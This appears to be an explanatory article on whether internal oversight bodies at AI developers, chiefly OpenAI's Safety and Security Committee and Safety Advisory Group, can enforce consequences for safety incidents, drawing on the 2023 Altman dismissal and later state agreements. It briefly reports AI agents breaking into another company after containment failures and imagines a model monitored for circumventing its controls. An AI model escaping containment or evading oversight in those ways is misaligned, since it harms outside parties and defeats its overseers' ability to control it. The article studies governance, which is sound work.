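# Whether internal oversight bodies at AI developers can enforce consequences for reported safety incidents

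## What enforcing a consequence requires, and which bodies at AI companies could do it

Companies that develop advanced AI systems have internal bodies for safety, such as board committees, staff advisory groups, responsible officers and hotlines. Employees can tell these bodies about safety incidents, such as a model that got out of its test environment or a safeguard that stopped working. If they believe the company has broken its own published safety policy, they can also file a noncompliance report. Here, an internal oversight body is any board, committee, officer or unit that a company sets up to receive such reports or to check its safety decisions. An external enforcement body is a regulator, attorney general, court or other public authority that can compel or penalise a company under law.

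People disagree about how much internal oversight bodies can do. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the OpenAI nonprofit's board, said the committee can request delays to model releases but declined to say whether it had ever halted one (Fortune, 2025). Caputo argued in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) that safety teams inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent of the chief executive. In autumn 2026, three dismissed members of OpenAI's safety teams alleged that the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

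Part of the disagreement comes from the word "enforce", which covers several quite different acts.

### From a report to a consequence

To enforce a consequence, someone has to receive the report, and someone has to investigate it and determine what happened and whether it broke a rule. A person with authority can then order a repair, halt the work until the repair is done, discipline the people responsible, remove an executive who is at fault, or disclose the matter to the authorities or the public. Few reports need all of these steps; a misconfigured filter, for example, may need only an afternoon's work.

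Repairs and halts are remediation, which means changes that deal with the fault behind an incident, such as fixing a safeguard, stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. Discipline and removal are sanctions, which penalise a person, team or company for its part in the incident. A company has its own reasons to remediate, since a broken safeguard exposes it to liability and embarrassment, and it can often fix one without humiliating anyone. A sanction always has a target, who may be the person who decides on sanctions. An outsider can therefore infer little from a company's good record of repairs about whether it would ever penalise a senior manager.

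OpenAI's published procedures cover remediation in fair detail. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes an internal plan for AI safety incidents. OpenAI may learn of a potential incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff judge whether it counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams contain it and look for the root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then works on longer-term fixes, may hold a retrospective, and analyses whether the law requires a report to the authorities. No step in this process concerns penalties for people. OpenAI also commits to a remediation plan, another form of repair, if it finds that it has departed from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose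 AI.

The closest thing to a sanction is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for judging dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating reports of noncompliance and to taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it substantiates them. That could mean a patched filter or a dismissal, and the clause does not specify who decides. OpenAI is more specific about its customers, and its example safeguards include permanent bans for users who violate its usage policies. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A pause on that scale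 is an expensive form of remediation, but it need not involve a sanction on anyone.

### Whether a body can act against management

The hard cases, a minority of safety reports, bring an oversight body into conflict with its own management. For these, Caputo looks to the independent agencies of the US government. The Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from government securities, so it needs no appropriation from Congress. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president cannot remove them without cause. Caputo argues that without these protections, a president could overheat the economy before every election.

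His comparison yields four tests for a body inside a company: who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who funds it, and who supplies its information. A fifth test is whether anyone has to follow its decisions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of staff that reviews risk assessments and safeguards, does badly on nearly all of these. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework. The membership rules contain no protection against removal. The earlier version that Caputo examined had the chief executive consult the board on appointments, but the April 2025 rules don't mention consultation. The SAG can find safeguards adequate, ask for more evaluation, or find them inadequate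 and recommend something better, and it commits to keeping its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership makes the final decision and may make it without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

The SAG does well only on the test of information, because it receives the reports on capabilities and safeguards. But this creates a difficulty for the board, whose directors work part-time and learn most of what they know from the company's staff. Caputo objects that the board is supposed to counterbalance the chief executive using information from groups whose membership the chief executive controls. If a technical team saw a risk and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend that nobody act. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a spokesperson as saying that in 2025 OpenAI spread its preparedness work over several teams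 and consolidated governance under the SAG. If anything, this makes the board more dependent on that one group. The SSC can partly address the problem by requiring reports from leadership, but it has to know which reports to ask for.

The same tests separate four offices that people outside large organisations tend to run together.

A compliance unit checks whether the company follows the law and its own policies. OpenAI has a Chief Compliance Officer, and its legal and compliance reviews are meant to keep risk management in line with the Frontier Governance Framework. A compliance unit is normally part of management. It can investigate and often has a say in discipline, but its staff depend for their jobs on the executives they may have to investigate.

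Internal audit tests whether the company's controls work, and ideally reports to the board of directors as well as to management. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023) describes it as a possible independent ally for directors who would otherwise depend on management for information. Auditors can establish that a documented safeguard isn't used in practice, but someone else must act on their findings.

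A board committee is a group of directors. Executives do not outrank it, and the full board can normally dismiss the chief executive. The committee is the only one of the four bodies that can both be independent and make binding decisions. Its weakness is getting the information it needs.

An ombuds is a neutral office that hears concerns in confidence and can mediate or make recommendations. It can be highly independent and still have no power to enforce consequences. Under the existing standards in the International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026), an ombuds reports to the highest authority possible, sits outside the ordinary reporting lines, and runs its own budget and staff without undue influence. Under the same standards, it has no enforcement or disciplinary role outside its own office. It does not adjudicate, take part in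 disciplinary or grievance processes, or conduct formal investigations. It keeps no permanent records of confidential information, and it acts on a person's case only with that person's permission, unless it can act without revealing who came to it.

An ombuds also cannot receive formal notice of a complaint on the organisation's behalf, so an engineer who reports a safety incident only to the ombuds has not formally notified the company.

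These limits are deliberate. People will speak freely to an ombuds if doing so triggers no action without their consent, and an ombuds with power to punish would lose that trust. The International Ombuds Association's draft revision of January 2026 drops the sentence about enforcement but keeps the bar on adjudication, discipline and formal investigation. According to the association's *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics*, the board was seeking a last round of comments from members on the revisions in mid-2026. Public bodies follow much the same model. Most ombuds in US federal agencies make no decisions that bind their agency, according to *Recommendation 2016-5* (2016) from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges every state to adopt a model act that would put the powers, limits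 and confidentiality of ombuds offices into law.

### The bodies at six companies

The table lists collective bodies. The OpenAI entries draw on the two frameworks and on the SSC membership that OpenAI announced in September 2024. The Anthropic entries draw on the Transparency Hub, a web page where Anthropic describes its safety commitments, as updated in July 2026. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta date from April 2023, when Schuett and colleagues described these bodies. "Not checked" means the entry isn't based on a current company document, though the company may well have published one.

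| Body | Members | Answers to | Strongest published power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman (September 2024) | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit | With the full board, delay a release until safety concerns are addressed |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Staff on one-year terms; Sandhini Agarwal was chair in April 2025 | OpenAI leadership | Recommend safeguards, or conditions for a release |
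| OpenAI Ireland Limited: board of directors | Not named in the Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated in the framework | Oversee systemic risk for EU purposes |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees without a financial stake; not named on the Transparency Hub | Not stated on the hub | Elect directors, in time a majority of the board |
| Google DeepMind: Institutional Review Committee | Not checked | Not checked | Oversee the human rights policy (2023); current powers not checked |
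| Microsoft: AETHER Committee | Not checked | Company leadership (2023) | Advise leadership (2023); current powers not checked |
| Meta: Oversight Board | Not checked | Not checked | Binding decisions on Facebook and Instagram content (2023); current powers not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a technology company can agree to let a separate body bind it. In 2023, however, the board's binding decisions covered content on two social networks, not the release of AI models. DeepMind's committee, by contrast, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures, according to Schuett and colleagues.

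Advisory bodies have also shut down or lost most of their members quickly. Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid resistance to some of its members. At Axon, a maker of police equipment, nine of the eleven members of an AI ethics board resigned in 2022 because the company had announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Members without a binding vote can still protest by resigning publicly, but they cannot repeat that protest once they have left.

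Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, which is a different kind of power from the power to halt. It also receives the company's risk reports, as the board does. A trustee alarmed by an incident could therefore try to change who sits on the board, but this is slow and affects management only through the directors elected.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe channels for raising concerns in these documents, but call none of them an ombuds. Anthropic lists three for its staff: an emergency alert system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI refers employees to its Raising Concerns Policy. Either company could have an ombuds for workplace matters, or an unadvertised one. Whether the other four companies have an ombuds is an open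 question.

### A switched-off monitor

To see where a report can stop, suppose an engineer works at a company with OpenAI's published rules. The company uses a new model internally, and a monitoring system watches the model for attempts to get round its controls. (OpenAI's November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk* includes close monitoring of behaviour among its measures for internal deployment.) The engineer discovers that the monitor has been off for nine days. The department head ordered it turned off because false alarms were slowing the work and a public release was two weeks away.

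She must first choose whom to tell. If there is an ombuds and she tells only the ombuds, the company has no formal notice, and the matter may go no further unless she agrees. If she uses the incident channel, staff must decide whether a switched-off monitor is an AI safety incident. Nobody has been hurt, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. A reviewer could, quite possibly in good faith, log the report as an engineering fault and close it.

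If a report passes triage, a response team looks for the root cause. Suppose the alarm threshold was set too low and a department head also put the schedule before the safeguard. The team could name either as the cause. Naming the first leads to a new threshold, while naming the second raises a question about the department head, who works for the same company as the investigators.

The repair is the easy part. Somebody turns the monitor back on, and few managers would want their name on a refusal.

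Delaying the release is harder. The SAG can review whether the safeguards were sufficient and recommend a delay so that staff can search nine days of records for anything the monitor missed. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept the remaining risk. The directors could reverse that decision if they hear of it, but OpenAI's clause on noncompliance doesn't require anyone to pass a substantiated report to the board. Unless leadership mentions the nine days when briefing the board on the release, or a director asks about the monitor, the engineer's report goes no further than the executive who wanted the release.

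Disclosure depends on whether company staff separately judge that the event meets the legal criteria for a report to the authorities. A gap in monitoring with no known harm might well not meet those criteria.

Neither framework has a procedure for disciplining the department head, so his superiors decide under whatever employment rules the company has, and the engineer has no published right to learn what they decided. If the chief executive approved the switch-off, nobody in the ordinary chain of command can impose a penalty. The decision then falls to the directors, whose most severe sanction is dismissal. OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023.

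## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. He returned to the job five days later. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the directors had acted within their authority. However, they could not sustain their decision against opposition from the company's staff and its main investor. Safety reporting played an indirect part in these events.

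### From dismissal to reinstatement

When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it described the nonprofit's board as the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities. Most directors were independent, and those directors held no equity in the company. Such boards ordinarily choose and evaluate the chief executive, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said in 2026. He was a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Altman over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Schizer said a board may discharge a chief executive if it finds that he isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

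Four of the board's six members removed the other two, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. They did not consult OpenAI's largest investors, according to Fortune (2023). Brockman could have stayed on as an executive but quit in protest.

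The board's public reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The statement gave no example. Before the dismissal, Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he testified he had spent months gathering evidence.

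The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She promptly began working to bring Altman back. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, who then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who left with him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever also signed the letter.

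On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI made Altman's return official on 29 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### What the directors had heard about safety reviews

At the time, Microsoft and OpenAI shared a body for reviewing new models, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described it in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies had set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The joint board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft's paper mentions no penalty for skipping a review.

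In winter 2022, Altman told the nonprofit's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Optimist*, a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the joint board's approval, according to a New York Times story of June 2024 republished by the NZ Herald. His evidence was second-hand, and Microsoft denied the claim at the time, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted. If he was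 right, Microsoft ignored a review it had helped to create. Kokotajlo also complained more broadly that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

The 2026 trial added sworn testimony about another model. Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. This is better evidence than the India story because Murati was describing her own conversation, but it does not establish whether Altman lied or misunderstood his lawyers. Musk's lawyer put a similar allegation to Schizer, that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped review. Schizer replied that, if this was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

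Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reported that Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced extreme concern about a launch that had not been adequately communicated to it. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

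Altman mostly said he was unaware of such accusations or asked to see the specific testimony when Musk's lawyer pressed him about them. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman in 2023.

### WilmerHale's conclusion

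The main evidence that the dismissal was not a safety decision comes from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. The firm also found that the directors' public statement had given their reasons accurately.

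The summary has limits as evidence. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the Deployment Safety Board episodes, or whether it considered them at all. The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the leadership change that came with Altman's return, and they had to decide whether to endorse that return. These limits do not mean the findings are wrong.

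The summary and the former directors' accounts are also easier to reconcile than they look, because a director can believe that GPT-4 is safe to release and still object to a false account of which reviews it has passed. That objection is about candour, on safety reviews among other subjects. On this reading, safety reporting contributed to the dismissal as evidence that the board couldn't rely on Altman's word. WilmerHale's summary doesn't mention any incident or noncompliance report that triggered the dismissal.

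This makes the case a poor test of whether a board would punish an executive for a dangerous release, but a better test of what a board can do when it believes an executive is keeping it from learning about one.

### Why a valid decision did not hold

No court or regulator overruled the directors. They reversed themselves, because by 21 November the alternative was a company with hardly any staff.

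Money probably influenced the staff's reaction. Employees with equity stood to lose money, in some cases a great deal, if the company collapsed. Sutskever estimated in 2026 that his holding was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), though OpenAI was worth far less in 2023. The independent directors held no equity, which protected their judgement from financial pressure but also meant they were asking employees to bear a loss they would not share.

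Equity wasn't the only reason employees signed the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to make safety a priority. She signed despite serious doubts about how OpenAI was changing, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees thought Altman had been honest with his board.

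Microsoft's position made the letter a much greater threat to the board. Between 2019 and the trial, Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and it supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to build its models, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Employees who threaten to resign normally risk their income and their projects. Nadella's offer removed much of that risk, because they could keep working together under the same leader at a company that already had the computers. The directors could not make a comparable offer to employees who stayed.

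The directors also gave staff very little reason to stay. Transformer's *Book Review* of two books on OpenAI remarks that the phrase "consistently candid" seemed almost designed to invite speculation. Hagey's account suggests that the directors didn't say more because Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence about Altman's management, and they felt they couldn't reveal that it came from her. Any body that receives confidential complaints will face a similar problem, because publishing its evidence may expose the people who came forward, while withholding it means asking everyone else to accept a severe penalty on trust.

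### The case that the board failed through poor process

On another reading, the directors had all the power they needed and used it badly. WilmerHale's findings support this reading. It found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, and did not make a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. They believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct left the board free to dismiss him but did not require it to.

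Murati's testimony also supports this. She said that Altman was not always candid with her, but that her complaints were about management, and she criticised the board for not following a trustworthy process, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. She supported the efforts to reinstate him and said that the directors' handling of the dismissal had caused "complete and utter chaos". Toner said in a deposition that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would decide it. If Toner was right, the board could have changed the outcome by securing Murati's support before it acted.

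The directors could also have taken a milder step, either giving Altman a formal warning or requiring the Deployment Safety Board to report its decisions directly to them. Direct reporting would have dealt with the disputed GPT-4 approvals without a dismissal, but it would not have addressed the other complaints.

Better explanations alone might not have been enough, however. Sutskever had gathered the evidence and Murati had supplied some of it, so they knew far more than the ordinary employee, yet both came to support Altman's return. Murati said she did so because OpenAI faced a "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she repeated in June 2026 that the company would probably have broken up without him. Evidence about Altman's candour could not settle whether OpenAI would survive, which was the question by the time the two changed course.

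The directors would have needed support from senior staff and Microsoft before they acted. Seeking it would have been sensible, but it would have given Altman and his allies time to organise, which they did effectively even without notice. It would also have given Microsoft an informal say in a decision that formally belonged to the nonprofit. The process argument is right about the directors' mistakes, but a board that needs its main investor's consent to dismiss the chief executive has less power in practice than its legal documents give it.

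After the review, OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Later in 2024 it set up the Safety and Security Committee. The hotline gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive, which the 2023 board needed. Campbell testified that she had worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return, because they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

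## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. The board had dismissed him in 2023 because the directors distrusted him. The committee's power to hold back a model is much narrower, and using it leaves everyone in their job and gives staff far less reason to revolt. No one outside OpenAI had a legal basis for insisting that the committee keep this power until October 2025.

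### From advice to a power of delay

The first version of the committee was not independent of management. OpenAI (2024) announced that its directors were Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the company's chief executive. Five senior technical employees under Altman joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and could then make recommendations to the full board, which could reject them. Altman was still a member when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

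At the end of its review, the committee recommended independent governance for safety, and the board agreed. OpenAI described the new arrangement in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter became chair, and the new list of members did not include Altman, Taylor, or any employee. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and the committee would receive regular reports on models already in use. It would also approve a new safety framework for model launches.

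The committee held the power to delay a release "along with the full board". Altman was still on the board, so it mattered whether the committee could act alone. The resolution that the directors signed on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, presumably specifies this, but OpenAI has not published it.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states could object. They agreed not to, subject to conditions. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, which the California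 Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit. A day later, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out very similar terms.

Under both texts, the committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Neither text requires a vote of the full board for this.

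The committee belongs to the nonprofit, while the PBC is a separate company with its own directors. The California memorandum therefore requires the two to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. On its face, this is stronger than a power to delay a release, which works only if someone notices a problem in time and acts on it. A company that needs approval must wait until the committee gives it. How much stronger the approval right is depends on which actions count as safety and security, and OpenAI was required to give the contract only to the attorney general.

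The agreements also require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a model whose safety was in doubt because a competitor was taking customers would break this rule. The violation would be hard to prove, because a director can nearly always find a reason connected with the mission for releasing a model, for instance that people will benefit from it or that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead.

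Kolter cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety. This only partly solves the problem of directors knowing only what management tells them, because Kolter is entitled only to information the directors receive. If executives omit a nine-day gap in monitoring from the board's papers, he won't read about it either.

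Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the agreements mainly made those powers more durable. The nonprofit must now give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

### What the attorneys general can do about a breach

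Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general could ask a judge to enforce a term, for example by ordering OpenAI to sign the contract on approval rights. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach and no automatic consequence, such as undoing the restructuring. California based its decision on information OpenAI supplied and reserved all its rights, so it could presumably revisit the decision if that information proved false. The memorandum gives employees and members of the public no right to enforce it.

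The attorney general also has some ways to find out about a breach. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of the PBC every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control of the PBC, and it pays for any experts the office hires to review them. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Kathleen Jennings, the current attorney general, has said "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring.

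California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. As far as press accounts show, the suit does not rely on the memorandum. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims against both the nonprofit and the PBC, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. The memorandum provides no such penalties, which may be one reason the state chose to sue under ordinary statutes.

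*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the attorney general's office detailed information about its incidents. In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised the office timely information about its operations. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

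### Two formal delays

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter could have answered him, but was keeping the committee's proceedings confidential.

He did answer on 12 May 2026, as a witness in Musk's suit, testifying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript and calls the testimony encouraging, although it has strong reason to play down the committee's record.

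This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that an internal oversight body at an AI company has held up a release. In the quoted answers, Kolter does not identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the faults that needed repair. He had chaired the committee for about twenty months when he testified, so both requests may predate the agreements with the attorneys general. He also spoke of requests, whereas the agreements let the committee *require* a delay. If management agreed each time, the committee's power to require a delay was not tested.

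The lack of pushback is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's executives may accept the committee's authority, as intended, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. Executives could grant two weeks for another round of tests much more easily than six months while a competitor sells a similar model. The testimony doesn't show which kind of delay the committee requested.

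Informal delays may matter more in practice than the formal power to stop a release. The committee can slow a launch without accusing anyone of wrongdoing by refusing to finish its review until it has seen more data, and staff who expect its questions may prepare answers earlier. This influences releases only when the committee knows which problems to ask about.

In its November 2026 statement on managing frontier risk, OpenAI says that the committee oversees the company's decisions and that staff may also review them with the Safety Advisory Group. By then, OpenAI had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Management can hold back a model on its own, so this adds to the evidence about the committee only if the committee took part in the decision.

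### Part-time members, shared directors and no known staff

Much of the criticism of the committee's capacity comes from Not For Private Gain, whose September 2026 report was written by people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They want the attorneys general to press OpenAI harder, and they tend to treat missing information as a warning sign. But they cite sources for most of their evidence and identify the terms OpenAI has kept, including the committee's power over releases.

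Not For Private Gain's main complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it has hired people to make grants. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who co-wrote the report, had said in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

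Taylor was answering a question about safety research, and the nonprofit doesn't need to do that research to oversee the people who do. Under OpenAI's 2024 design, the committee can also get help from the company's safety and security teams, which it deals with regularly. That may be enough for an ordinary release, because a committee that only has to decide whether a model is ready can send management back for better evidence. But it is poorly placed to discover something that management hasn't noticed or mentioned. For example, it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

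The nonprofit could probably fix the staff shortage itself. Under the California memorandum, the PBC must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably requires, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that means, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the directors most likely haven't asked for any or don't think they need any.

The nonprofit's directors are mostly the same people as the PBC's. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the PBC's. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had added two more directors to both boards in July, David Vélez of the bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Both run companies that are customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. The rule that directors consider only the mission in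 safety matters exists for people who sit on both boards, who would otherwise have to weigh a halt against the PBC's interests.

The agreements called for the nonprofit to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would serve only on its board. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. His appointment meets Delaware's condition of at least two such directors, including Kolter. California's condition calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. This could mean that a director already in office in October 2025 would leave the PBC's board. That reading seems strained, since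 the purpose was to have a second independent director and there now is one. The foundation linked the appointment to the 2025 commitments but did not expressly say that it fulfils the commitment to a second director.

Christiano's appointment also makes it less plausible that OpenAI picks only overseers it is comfortable with. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and asked the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is itself difficult to judge by that standard. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents by the time Christiano was appointed,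 according to a TechCrunch story relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

The PBC's first public report on its progress towards the mission could have supplied some of the missing detail. The memorandum requires one "at least annually", which suggests a first report by about the end of October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and none seems to have appeared by mid-November. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late. The memorandum also doesn't require the report to cover the committee's decisions, although Not For Private Gain has asked for that.

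### Two frameworks with different promises

To review a release, the committee needs a standard for judging the company's safety work. Two OpenAI documents could serve as that standard, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Not For Private Gain calls the second a "watered-down version" of the first and lists the differences shown in the table.

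| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches critical capabilities | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | Work with them on evaluations and stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may" obtain outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models in use only inside OpenAI | Within its scope | Largely outside its scope |

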